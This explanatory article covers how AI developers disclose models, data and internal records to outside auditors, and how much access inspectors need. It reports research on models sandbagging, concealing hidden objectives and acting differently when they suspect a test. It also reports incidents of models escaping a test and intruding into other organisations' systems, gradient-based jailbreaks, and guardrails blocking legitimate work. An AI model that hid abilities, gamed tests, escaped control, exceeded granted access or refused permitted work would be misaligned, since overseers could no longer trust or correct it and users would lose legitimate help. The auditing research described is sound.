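# Disclosure of AI models and training data to outside inspection, and the constraints on it

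## What can be disclosed, to whom, and on what terms

An AI developer knows things about its models that outsiders don't, such as what text they were trained on, how they did on tests it never made public, and what went wrong when its own staff used them. Disclosure means sharing some of that knowledge, or the model itself, with people outside the company. Outside inspection is the examination of a model, its data or its developer's practices by people the developer does not employ. It can go only as deep as disclosure allows, which at present is rarely very deep. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), most outside assessments rely on public information and public products, which seldom show under what conditions a developer ran a test, or whether it softened or withheld a bad result.

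Most of the argument concerns large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude. Such a model is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic whose result depends on billions of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights. In the first and longest stage, pretraining, a program feeds the network trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) in batches, adjusting the weights after each batch so that the network predicts the next token slightly better. Fine-tuning then trains the network on a much smaller set of chosen examples, which turns it from a text predictor into an assistant that answers questions and declines some requests.

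### What a developer holds

The weights are the numbers a model uses to compute its outputs. Anyone who has the weights file can run the model without the developer's knowledge, test it as often as they like, examine its internal computations and fine-tune it to behave differently. But they cannot read the model's training history from the weights, which contain no list of the documents used to train it.

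Code is easier to read. A developer writes programs to gather and filter the training text, train the model, and run the finished model. An outsider can learn from these programs which documents the developer threw away and which behaviour it rewarded.

Training data helps show whether a model's good score reflects ability or memory. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), which presents a model family from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American nonprofit, describes how this problem arises in reinforcement learning, where a model earns a reward for a correct answer. Researchers often test reinforcement learning on models whose earlier training data they have never seen. If that data contained the test questions, meaningless rewards can raise the score as much as real ones, and researchers who can't see the data have no way to find out why the score rose.

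Developers also save copies of the weights during training. An outsider with access to these copies, called checkpoints, can find out when an ability appeared, or restart training from one of them with something changed. Ai2 published 1,707 checkpoints, mostly 1,000 training steps apart, for the five small models in its November 2026 release, *Introducing Olmicro*.

Test results show what a developer looked for and what it found, though a score means little without the test conditions. Logs record what a model did, step by step, and can reveal incidents if someone searches the right ones. In July 2026 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, disclosed three cases in which its models had gained unauthorized access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had searched about 141,000 transcripts to find them, but the search had missed some transcripts. *An alignment assessment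 of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff found the missing transcripts in August, while preparing material to share with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The missing transcripts contained a fourth incident, so preparing for an outside reader improved what the company knew about its own models.

A company can also disclose internal documents, such as risk assessments, minutes, and records of who approved a release and why. Outsiders can learn from these what the company believed at the time and whether it followed its own rules. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors also interview staff and examine how the company allocates its computing power.

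### Who sees it, and on what terms

A developer decides separately what to disclose, who may see it, and what they may do with it. For example, it can release a training set for anyone to copy freely, or let one expert inspect the same set in a locked room.

A developer that publishes a model or its training data gives access to everyone, including competitors and criminals, and cannot take it back. Vetted researchers apply for access and say what they want it for. Auditors work under a contract, and the company under audit often pays them. Regulators can demand what the law entitles them to. A court can make one side in a lawsuit open its records to the other, usually under an order that restricts further disclosure. In copyright suits brought by authors, OpenAI agreed in 2024 to let the authors' representatives inspect training data on a secured computer with no internet connection. These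 groups also use their access differently. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, lists red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), auditing and access for outside researchers as forms of external scrutiny.

The terms of disclosure range from free copying, to use of the model on a service the developer controls, to viewing under a confidentiality agreement. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a company could show its most sensitive material to only part of an audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. The full report might then go to the board and in some cases a regulator, and a redacted version to the public. They point out that companies already show their accounts to financial auditors and possible buyers, and give hired hackers access to their networks.

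Two METR assessments of Anthropic from autumn 2026 show how much the terms of disclosure matter. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based on a single internal document. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or cut any part of it, but cut nothing. By mid-October, the company had given METR employee-level access to its internal systems, as Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, drew on a high level of access to company data. This time METR could publish its main conclusions freely and tell readers where they relied on redacted material. But the deeper access had also brought more secrets into the draft, and Anthropic removed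 most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers move faster.

### Open weights, open source, transparency and inspection

Companies and journalists use "open" for models that have little in common. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, whether or not anything else is released. The Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that maintains the definition of open-source software, objects that weights alone show only the result of training, and that without the training code and a full account of the data, others cannot replicate the training or find out where a bias was introduced.

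The Open Source Initiative (2024) released version 1.0 of *The Open Source AI Definition*, its standard for AI, in October 2024 after a long public drafting process. It starts from four freedoms: anyone may use the system for any purpose, study how it works, modify it, and share it with or without changes. People can exercise those freedoms only if they have the materials that a developer would want for changing the system. The definition's second release candidate lists three: the parameters, meaning the weights and other settings; the complete code for processing the data and for training and running the model; and "data information" detailed enough that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system". The final version kept that phrase, as BigDATAwire (2024) reported, and does not require the developer to release the data itself.

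Bruce Schneier, a writer on computer security, objects to that omission in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of "Open Source AI"*. He argues that training data is a neural network's source code, since it is how the model gets programmed, and that a definition of open source that lets the source stay secret makes no sense. The Open Source Initiative rejects the comparison in its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*. It says that people who modify a trained model do not necessarily go back to its data, and that the volunteers who helped draft the definition judged the training and data-processing code more important for that purpose.

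Whether modifying a model requires its training data depends on what "modify" means. Someone who wants a model to write better legal letters can fine-tune the weights without the original data. But finding out why the model favours one party in a dispute, or building a version that wasn't trained on a certain source, requires the data or something very close to it.

The Initiative also has a practical argument. Laws that permit training on a text often forbid passing the text on. Patients have a right to keep their records private, and a work in the public domain in one country may be under copyright in the next. So its answers sort training data into four classes. Data that anyone may reshare must be shared. For data on the public web, and for data that others can obtain, perhaps for a fee, the developer must say where to get it. Data that nobody may share needs a description so thorough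 that a hospital, say, could build a dataset of the same structure from its own patients. (This is a little stricter than the release candidate, which asks for a listing of public data and not for copies.)

Bradley Kühn of the nonprofit Software Freedom Conservancy objected in *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of "Open Source"* (2024) that the public still could not reproduce the making of an "open source" model. He blamed the Initiative's wish for a definition that some existing system could meet. Ayah Bdeir, who then led AI strategy at Mozilla, defended the compromise at its launch for a similar reason, arguing that a purer standard that no developer would meet might backfire.

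Two years on, the compromise has not led the developers of well-known models to meet the definition. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases and finds that none includes the data recipe the definition requires. In the Initiative's own trials in 2024, Meta's Llama 2, xAI's Grok, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Mistral's Mixtral all failed because of missing components or restrictive licences. OLMo, the predecessor of Olmo 3, and Pythia, a research model from the nonprofit EleutherAI, passed, but their developers had published the training data anyway. So far, the concession on data has changed less than either side expected, at least for general-purpose language models. It may yet matter in medicine, where the Initiative says it is needed.

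Money also limits the freedom to rebuild, because the skilled person in the definition needs outside funding to do it. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that training their 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 56 days on 1,024 high-end chips, or $2.75 million at rental prices, excluding the experiments that led to the recipe.

Transparency and inspection both differ from either kind of release. Transparency consists of published statements, such as a model's test scores, a summary of its data, or a risk report. Inspection means checking whether such statements are true. Brundage and colleagues argue that statements alone are not enough for well-founded trust in the most capable systems, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and require expertise to interpret, and because other industries have a poor record of assessing themselves.

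Three models show how far apart these notions can come.

Qwen 3, from the Chinese company Alibaba, has open weights, so anyone can run and probe the 32-billion-parameter version. Alibaba's technical report also gives the number of training tokens, about 36 trillion. But Ettinger and colleagues count Qwen 3 among the models whose developers do not reveal their pretraining data, and they add that Alibaba never released the base version of the 32-billion-parameter model, from before fine-tuning. Outsiders can therefore test Alibaba's claims about the model's behaviour but cannot check its claims about the data.

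Olmo 3 comes close to Qwen 3 on reasoning tests, and its developers published nearly everything, including the weights, the pretraining mix of roughly 6 trillion tokens, the pool of 9 trillion from which they drew it, the code, the checkpoints and the training logs. Readers can check statements about the data for themselves, and can even trace a passage of the model's reasoning back to the documents it learned from. But somebody still has to examine this material before it counts as inspected, and 6 trillion tokens are more than any person could read.

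Anthropic publishes neither Claude's weights nor its training data, but outsiders have checked one of the company's public statements against the private record. In August 2026 Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compared this with the private version of the same report, which METR had read. The private version put the central estimate just under two and called it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. The public statement was accurate but incomplete, since it gave readers little indication of how close the estimate was to two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, and thought it plausible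 that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Outsiders could not learn this kind of thing about Alibaba by testing Qwen 3's weights, however thoroughly. But the public has to trust METR, because most of the evidence behind the speed-up finding is not public.

### How release practice changed

For most of the 2010s, researchers who built a language model commonly published it. OpenAI broke with this practice in February 2019 with GPT-2, a model of 1.5 billion parameters that wrote unusually fluent text. The company cited the danger of fake news, impersonation and spam, and at first released only a small version. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Before then, it shared the larger versions with a few research groups under agreement. In this staged release, OpenAI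 varied what it disclosed, to whom and on what terms, and revised those choices as it learned more.

OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020 only as a paid service. The GPT-4 technical report of March 2023 gave many test scores but withheld the information the public would need to explain them: the model's size and architecture, the hardware and computing power, the make-up of the data, and the training method. OpenAI cited competition and safety, and said it planned to show further details to outside parties who could advise it on how much to publish.

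Other companies were becoming more open, at least with weights. In February 2023 Meta offered its Llama models to researchers who applied, and within about a week someone leaked the files publicly. That July Meta let almost anyone download Llama 2, though the licence required the very largest companies to ask permission first. Chinese developers, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, took the practice much further. DeepSeek released the weights of its reasoning model R1 for free in January 2025.

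By December 2026, Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, held more than 3 million public models, and developers had built over 170,000 variants of Qwen alone, according to *Hugging Face最新报告*, an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026). The same article says the best open models match the scores of closed ones two to five months later. Mozilla estimates the lag at about four months. Mozilla also counted eight open-weight models among the ten most used in August on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. It adds that a large American lab resumed releasing weights that summer, and that the US government debated a ban and decided against it.

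## How much access an outside inspector needs

The argument for outside inspection assumes that developers have a conflict of interest, that outsiders find things insiders miss, and that these findings change what developers do. Each premise is plausible but faces a good objection. Several of the objections are stronger when the inspector can see less, so people who agree that outsiders should inspect still disagree about how much access to give them.

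### The case for outside inspection

A company that tests its own model before launch wants it to pass. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) lists problems that a thorough outside audit could expose, including weak performance, security holes and poor risk management, any of which could damage the developer's reputation or lead to legal action. The same worries can affect how hard the company's own staff look for these problems.

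But outside assessors have interests too. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that evaluations of the most advanced models are expensive, technically complex and often dependent on privileged access to the system. An assessor who needs the developer's permission for the next test has a reason to avoid offending the developer in this one. This concern is weaker where a law or standard entitles the assessor to access, because access then depends less on the developer's goodwill.

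The clearest evidence that outsiders find what insiders miss comes from cases where outsiders could look freely. Casper and colleagues cite researchers who searched widely used training datasets and found hateful, sexual and child-abuse material that others had overlooked. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) adds that outside researchers and users often see real-world behaviour that may never come up in a controlled test, but that internal teams have the deepest technical access. If outsiders get only the access customers get, they will probably mostly repeat the company's own tests with worse tools, and the company might learn more by hiring extra testers. Outsiders add more when they bring a method or a suspicion that the company lacks and have enough access to follow it up.

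Some cases suggest that inspection findings can change companies' behaviour. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic gave British and American government testers several versions of their safeguards, along with documented vulnerabilities, so that the testers could find more. Even the prospect of an outside reader can help, as it did when Anthropic prepared its files for METR. But findings do not force companies to act, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes little consensus on how to disclose results or what should follow from them. Casper and colleagues argue that poor audits, among which they include black-box audits, can do harm by giving the public and regulators unfounded confidence.

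### Four kinds of access

Casper and colleagues borrowed the terms black-box, grey-box and white-box from software testing and added "outside-the-box". To see how these kinds of access differ, suppose an inspector suspects that a chatbot tells people what they want to hear about politics.

Black-box access lets the inspector send the model any input and study the output. For example, the inspector can pose as a conservative, then as a liberal, and compare the replies. This shows whether the chatbot panders on those prompts, but not whether it panders on prompts that nobody tried. If 3,000 randomly drawn prompts produce no failure, the inspector can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%, but only for prompts drawn in the same way. Such a sample can easily miss a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger.

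Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's inner workings, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word. The inspector can see whether the user's politics changed the probability of an answer even when the visible reply stayed the same. Probabilities alone don't show what inside the model caused the change.

White-box access covers the whole model: the weights, the activations (the intermediate numbers a network computes between input and output), the gradients (which give the effect of a small change in an input or a weight), and the ability to fine-tune. Casper and colleagues use political pandering as an example. The inspector trains a simple classifier to guess the user's politics from the chatbot's activations. If no classifier can do it, the activations probably don't encode the user's politics, which is better evidence that the chatbot doesn't pander than a large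 number of replies without pandering. The inspector can't learn from this test which training examples taught a model to pander.

Outside-the-box access covers training data, source code, documentation, deployment details and the results of internal tests. An inspector could learn from these that the people who rated the chatbot's answers during training mostly shared one political outlook, or that staff knew about the pandering before release. But without access to the model itself, the inspector can't find out how it answers a new prompt.

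Other writers define these levels of access differently. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), grey-box access means server logs, prompts and records of the tools an agent used, with no view of the model's internals, and white-box access includes the training data. Charnock and colleagues count fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data as grey-box, while Casper and colleagues count it as white-box. The phrase "grey-box audit" therefore tells readers little unless the auditor lists what they could do. One of the two conclusions of the 2024 paper is that auditors should always state their access and methods, because nobody can interpret the result otherwise.

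Casper and colleagues also describe "de facto white-box" access, in which the inspector can run any white-box method through the developer's service but cannot copy the weights. In their comparison, this arrangement allows every test on the model that full white-box access allows, so white-box inspection need not require the developer to hand over the weights.

### What inspectors miss when they can only ask

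When Casper and colleagues wrote, every publicly known outside audit of a leading closed model had been black-box. Some in the industry wanted to keep it that way. In 2021, Google had told EU lawmakers that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to its source code, and gave input/output auditing as an example.

The 2024 paper makes several arguments against relying on queries. Inspectors can try only a small fraction of the possible inputs, so their results depend on which ones they think of. They also cannot test the parts of a system separately. If a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, they can't tell whether the refusal came from the model or from a filter in front of it, which may be easy to remove. A developer who knows the test can adjust the model's answers to it without fixing the underlying flaw. Asking the model to explain itself doesn't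 help much, because language models' stated reasons often differ from what drove the answer.

With white-box access, an inspector can use gradients to guide the search for failures. A gradient shows which change to the input would make a bad output more likely, and an algorithm can follow it step by step. The resulting prompts often look like gibberish, so a human tester would rarely think of them. The inspector can also fine-tune the model to test whether a dangerous ability is still there, since a small number of harmful examples can undo most of a model's training to refuse.

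One of the paper's own examples slightly weakens its case. Researchers produced some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by running a gradient search on an open model and trying the resulting prompts on the closed ones. An inspector with only black-box access can therefore use white-box attacks developed on open models, at least while open and closed models have similar weaknesses.

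Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that any audit needs at least black-box access. It produces evidence about the actual system, works with any model design and, in their view, is guaranteed to reflect how the system would behave in practice. This is compatible with the claim by Casper and colleagues that black-box access is insufficient, since it can be necessary without being enough. *AI Integrity* (2026), which deals with backdoors and models secretly loyal to someone, calls black-box tests inadequate for finding either, but it cites Casper and colleagues for this, so it adds little independent evidence.

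Experiments with planted faults provide a more direct test. In 2025 Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue high scores from its training process instead of the intended task, and to conceal this. Four teams then tried to find the hidden objective without knowing what it was. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three succeeded. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) adds that the team limited to an API (a service that takes inputs and returns outputs) did not find it, while the teams with access to the weights and training data did. The result supports Casper and colleagues, but the experiment involved only one model and one team with API access. The successful teams also had both white-box and outside-the-box access, so the result alone does not show which mattered.

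*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder auditing game run at the UK AI Security Institute. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test, which could lead a developer to release a dangerous model with too few safeguards. A red team prepared five models. Two did worse on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and three were honest. The red team trained the sandbagging models to imitate a weaker model, and gave honest models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to draw false accusations.

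A blue team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers. It could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes, small classifiers for detecting signs of deception in a model's activations. The team classified one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly flagging all three honest models. The probes detected deception in a sandbagger, but the odd habits also triggered them.

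The team then got 80 more person-hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full ability of both sandbaggers. But the team's final score was only two out of five, because honest models sometimes improved too, which made them look like sandbaggers.

An inspector may be able to judge whether a model is dangerous by training it briefly and measuring what it can then do, without determining whether it had been hiding anything. That requires fine-tuning access. The method may also work less well outside the game. Taylor and colleagues warn that training may recover the abilities of a password-locked model more easily than those of a model that sandbags for its own reasons.

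### Models that recognise tests

Cen and Alur's claim that black-box results reflect behaviour in practice assumes that a model behaves the same way during tests. Recent models often detect that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Meta's Muse Spark all speculated in their written reasoning that they might be in a test.

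Apollo Research and OpenAI edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 partway through to check whether the model behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested. When they removed passages about being in a test, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. An inspector who could only send prompts and count bad outcomes would have reported a rate of about 13% and had no way to discover the higher one.

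Reading a model's reasoning reveals that it suspects it is being tested only if the model writes that suspicion down. Anthropic looked for unwritten awareness in the activations of its model Mythos Preview and found it in 6.5% of cases, while the model wrote down its awareness in 0.8%. Apollo Research therefore wants outside evaluators to have fine-tuning access, versions of the model with fewer safeguards, and intermediate activations, as well as the reasoning text. It also wants them to be able to use any method the developer has for suppressing evaluation awareness in its own tests. It proposes parity as the general rule, so that an outside evaluator gets whatever the company's own evaluators relied on, unless the company can show that this is unnecessary or that something else would work as well.

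Apollo Research evaluates models for the leading developers, so it would benefit from the access it recommends. The o3 experiment also required only the ability to edit the model's reasoning, which is much less than full white-box access. Probes can also give wrong results, as the blue team found. Still, the results weaken the assumption that a model that passes black-box tests will behave the same way in ordinary use, and more queries of the same kind won't solve this problem if the model recognises those as tests too.

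### Trading access for data and computing power

Goyal and colleagues, in a paper dated 25 November 2026, varied an inspector's access to the model, number of queries, and computing power together to find out when one can make up for a shortage of another. Most of this debate treats access as the only resource an inspector might lack.

Their method has four steps:

1. They choose an audit question and a way to score the answer.
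2. They train a small neural network, also called a probe, to play the auditor. It receives what an auditor with a given level of access would see and returns a verdict.
3. They repeat this for every combination of access level ℓ, number of queries n and probe size p. The probe's size, counted in parameters, stands in for computing power. The best score that any of their probe designs reaches with a combination is P(ℓ, n, p).
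4. They draw a line through all the combinations with the same score. This is a level curve, and it works like a contour line on a map, which joins places of equal height.

If a level curve runs from low access and many queries to high access and few queries, an auditor can trade one for the other, but extra queries make no difference where the curve runs parallel to the query axis. An auditor with those resources could achieve at least P, and possibly more, since someone might build a better probe. The true curves may therefore look different.

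One example is a test of lie detection in four open-weight language models. Each model judged simple statements true or false, under hidden instructions to answer honestly or to deceive. When instructed to deceive, Llama replied that Bishkek, the capital of Kyrgyzstan, was a type of Kyrgyz cuisine. A probe then classified each reply as honest or a lie, using the question and the reply but not the instructions. Its score is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen lie as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest reply, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

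These are the average scores for Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model with a 30,000-parameter probe. Each row includes everything in the rows above it. A "hidden layer" means the activations at one depth of the network.

| What the auditor sees | 100 transcripts | 180 transcripts | 1,000 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply text | 0.614 | 0.651 | 0.760 | 0.798 |
| Word probabilities | 0.691 | 0.753 | 0.856 | 0.883 |
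| One hidden layer | 0.849 | 0.884 | 0.948 | 0.961 |
| Four hidden layers | 0.885 | 0.907 | 0.962 | 0.975 |

An auditor with word probabilities and 3,000 transcripts can reach a score of about 0.88. The same score takes 180 transcripts with access to one hidden layer and 100 with access to four. At this level of quality, a developer that refused to show any activations could therefore compensate by supplying about 17 times as many transcripts as an auditor would need with one hidden layer. An auditor who wants a score of 0.95 needs a hidden layer, because word probabilities alone don't reach it even with 3,000 transcripts, the most that Goyal and colleagues tried.

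How well extra transcripts make up for shallower access also varies by model. On Llama, 3,000 transcripts with word probabilities score 0.915, still below the 0.936 for 100 transcripts with one hidden layer. On Qwen the gap is much wider, 0.884 against 0.983, while on Google's Gemma the two scores are almost equal. More computing power helps very little on any of them. When the auditor has 3,000 transcripts, a probe 25 times larger adds at most 0.035 at any access level.

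The other two tasks used small classifiers that the researchers trained themselves, each with five input features. In one, the auditor estimated a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people, across 1,650 classifiers. Internal access helped little, cutting the average error by 0.01 to 0.03. Larger probes cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, and more queries cut it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was large enough to use them. This makes sense because an auditor with enough outputs can calculate the gap from them alone.

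In the remaining task, an auditor tries to catch a cheating developer. The auditor sends a query to one of 1,500 classifiers, and the developer reports either the true response or the model's response to a different input, chosen so that the prediction flips but the confidence looks normal. An auditor who sees only the yes-or-no prediction scores 0.50, no better than guessing, regardless of the number of queries or the size of the probe. Access to the raw score behind the prediction adds 0.08 on average, the hidden layer nearest the output adds 0.06, and the hidden layer nearest the input adds another 0.05. The layer nearest the input probably helps because it retains the most information about what the model was given.

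Access was decisive for catching manipulation but made almost no difference to measuring unfairness. A developer willing to fake outputs might also fake activations, but that is harder because the activations in many layers would have to be consistent with one another and with the input.

### Whether deeper access stops paying

The lie-detection results are also the best argument against asking for full access to a model. On average, access to the first hidden layer added 0.13 to the auditor's score, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. If one layer gives most of the benefit, an auditor could ask for only that layer, which might also ease companies' worries about trade secrets.

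Sheshadri and colleagues report results that look even worse for deep access. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and trained them not to disclose it. An AI agent running on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model with different tools and submitted ten guesses. With ordinary chat, it found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, a black-box one that gave the model many fragments of plain text to continue outside the usual chat format, raised this to 58.0%. The next two best tools were also black-box. White-box tools helped on some models and hurt on others. One meant to push models toward honesty cut the success rate to 22.3%, because models began reporting faults they didn't have.

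Critics of white-box access can fairly use this result, and the usual excuse for planted faults doesn't help the other side much. Fine-tuning tends to leave readable traces in a model's activations, so these models should have been relatively easy targets for white-box tools. But there are other reasons for caution:

- The agent used the evidence badly. In one case a tool pointed to features about competitive programming, which was close to the hidden behaviour of cheating on code tests, and the agent went on asking generic questions. Stronger agents, or people, may do better.
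- Much of the winning tool's success came from models that had learned their behaviour by reading documents about it. Such models readily produce similar documents when given plain text to continue. On models that had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confessing, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.
- "Black-box" here includes more than a customer gets. An ordinary chat window doesn't let anyone bypass the chat format or write the start of the model's reply.

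Goyal and colleagues' lie-detection probes did much worse on kinds of lies they had not been trained on, such as a model choosing a wrong answer because the user had announced a harmful purpose. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In the harmful-purpose case it fell to 0.49 on Llama and 0.47 on Mistral, no better than chance. The probes may have learned partly to recognise the instruction to lie. Inspectors mostly worry about lies that nobody ordered, and probes of the first or sixth hidden layer cannot yet detect those reliably.

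Goyal and colleagues also didn't test fine-tuning or access to internal documents, so their finding of diminishing returns from hidden layers doesn't extend to either. In the sandbagging game, fine-tuning worked where reading activations had not. The sceptics are right that "more access" is a poor demand when nobody says what the access is for, but the evidence doesn't support them if they mean that black-box access is enough for every purpose.

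### Access levels for the EU Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which sets out how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act, calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access but doesn't list what that includes. It names three standards that could count as appropriate: best practice, the state of the art, and more innovative methods. Charnock and colleagues propose an access level for each, based on their own reading of the Code, and expect these pairings to change as practice does.

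| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Standard in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including the model's raw reasoning, training checkpoints, a version without training to refuse, and filters the evaluator can switch off | Topics included in and excluded from training, system prompt, safeguards, statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days | Best practice |
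| AL2 | Adds fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, word probabilities, and control over how the model picks words | Adds internal test methods and tool settings | At least 20 business days | State of the art |
| AL3 | Adds activations, gradients, custom fine-tuning objectives, and full access to filters | Adds full internal test reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days | More innovative |

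Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for significant jumps in ability, and AL3 for the largest jumps or when the release decision depends on the result. Even AL1 would be a change from current practice. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, which is enough to run existing tests but rarely enough to build new ones or repeat those that failed. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box access on a closed model. Four months later, Apollo Research argued that the state of the art should include access to activations, which would move it from AL3 to AL2.

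Charnock and colleagues say that model access, information and time do not appear to substitute for one another, because an inspector with the complete training data but only black-box access to the model may still miss a backdoor. The apparent conflict with Goyal and colleagues seems to arise because the two papers consider different tasks. Queries can replace internal access when the question is about average outputs, but not when the fault appears only on inputs that the inspector has no reason to try. Charnock and colleagues do acknowledge that deeper access can partly make up for limited time, because an inspector who can see word probabilities needs fewer samples for a precise estimate.

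This evidence fits a fixed ladder of access levels only loosely. Fine-tuning, the most useful tool in the sandbagging game, is available from AL2, but the single hidden layer that contributed most to lie detection is available only at AL3, along with gradients and everything else that developers are most reluctant to show. A level chosen by testing one model may also be inadequate for the next. With 3,000 transcripts and only the reply text, Goyal and colleagues' auditor ranked a lie and an honest reply in the wrong order about 9% of the time on Gemma and about 22% of the time on Mistral.

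## Publishing model weights: what it allows and what it risks

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware gets white-box access without a contract or deadline. This includes people who want to misuse the model.

### What outsiders gain

In June 2026 Z.ai, a Chinese company formerly known as Zhipu AI, released the weights of a model called GLM-5.2. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, downloaded them and ran the model on its own servers. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) confirms Z.ai's published scores on a science test and a mathematics test. Z.ai had also placed the model's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on a private programming test that CAISI wrote, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6. CAISI needed no help from Z.ai to run these tests.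 When it measured the abilities of closed American models, it used versions that the public can't get, with some safeguards switched off.

Published weights also let people outside the big companies study how models work inside. Goyal and colleagues could show their simulated auditor the hidden layers of four language models because the weights of all four were public. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) adds that some research, such as simulating how people behave online, including their toxic speech, needs a model without safety filters. It also points out that companies regularly retire closed models, after which nobody can repeat an experiment on them. A downloaded model stays the same for as long as someone keeps a copy.

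The developer of a closed model decides who may use it and for what, which sometimes hinders legitimate work. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported that in July 2026 OpenAI models escaped from an internal test and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Hugging Face wanted to use AI to investigate the break-in, but the guardrails on leading American models blocked its requests. It used GLM-5.2 instead, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

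Users of an open model also depend less on a single supplier. A hospital can run the model on its own machines without sending patient records to anyone, and no company can change or withdraw the hospital's copy. Thirty-two technology companies and industry groups made this argument to American policymakers in a joint statement, which Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) summarises. They added that a world relying on a few closed models would have single points of failure. Some signatories have a commercial interest in open models, such as Nvidia, which sells the chips that run them. But OpenAI, whose best models are closed, also signed.

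*Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, an essay published in the *Journal of Democracy* in December 2026, argues that open-weight models are the only thing that lets activists fight authoritarianism. That is an exaggeration, but an activist who runs a model at home doesn't have to reveal their questions to a company that a government could pressure. The best open models are hard to run at home, though. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) puts the minimum for Z.ai's next model at 217 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary PC has.

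### What weights do not show

Outsiders can't work out from the weights what a developer trained the model on, whom it paid to label data, or how much energy it used. Kapoor and colleagues give two examples of research that needs the training data. To find out whether a model amplifies a bias or just repeats it, a researcher has to compare the bias in the model with the bias in the data. Researchers also need the data to check whether a model scored well on a test only because the questions were in its training data. CAISI got around this second problem by writing its own test, but the bias comparison has no such workaround.

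Weights also contain no record of how people use the model, so open release makes the model's effects harder to inspect, even though the model itself is easier to inspect. The developer of a closed model has logs that an inspector can ask to see. Anthropic found its security incidents by searching transcripts of its own tests, but nobody could do the equivalent for an open model that thousands of people run on their own machines.

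### What the developer gives up

A developer can ask websites to stop offering a model, but it can't delete the copies people already have. It also doesn't see how people use them, so it can't detect misuse or ban an account. Kapoor and colleagues note that some hosting platforms know which models their customers run and could do part of this monitoring, but that doesn't help when someone runs the model privately. Anyone with the weights can also train the model further until it stops refusing dangerous requests.

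How much a developer loses by giving up these controls depends on how well they work on closed models. SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, gave the open-weight model GLM-5.2 hacking and biology tasks that could serve good or bad ends. The model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Claude Opus 4.7, a closed model, refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test.

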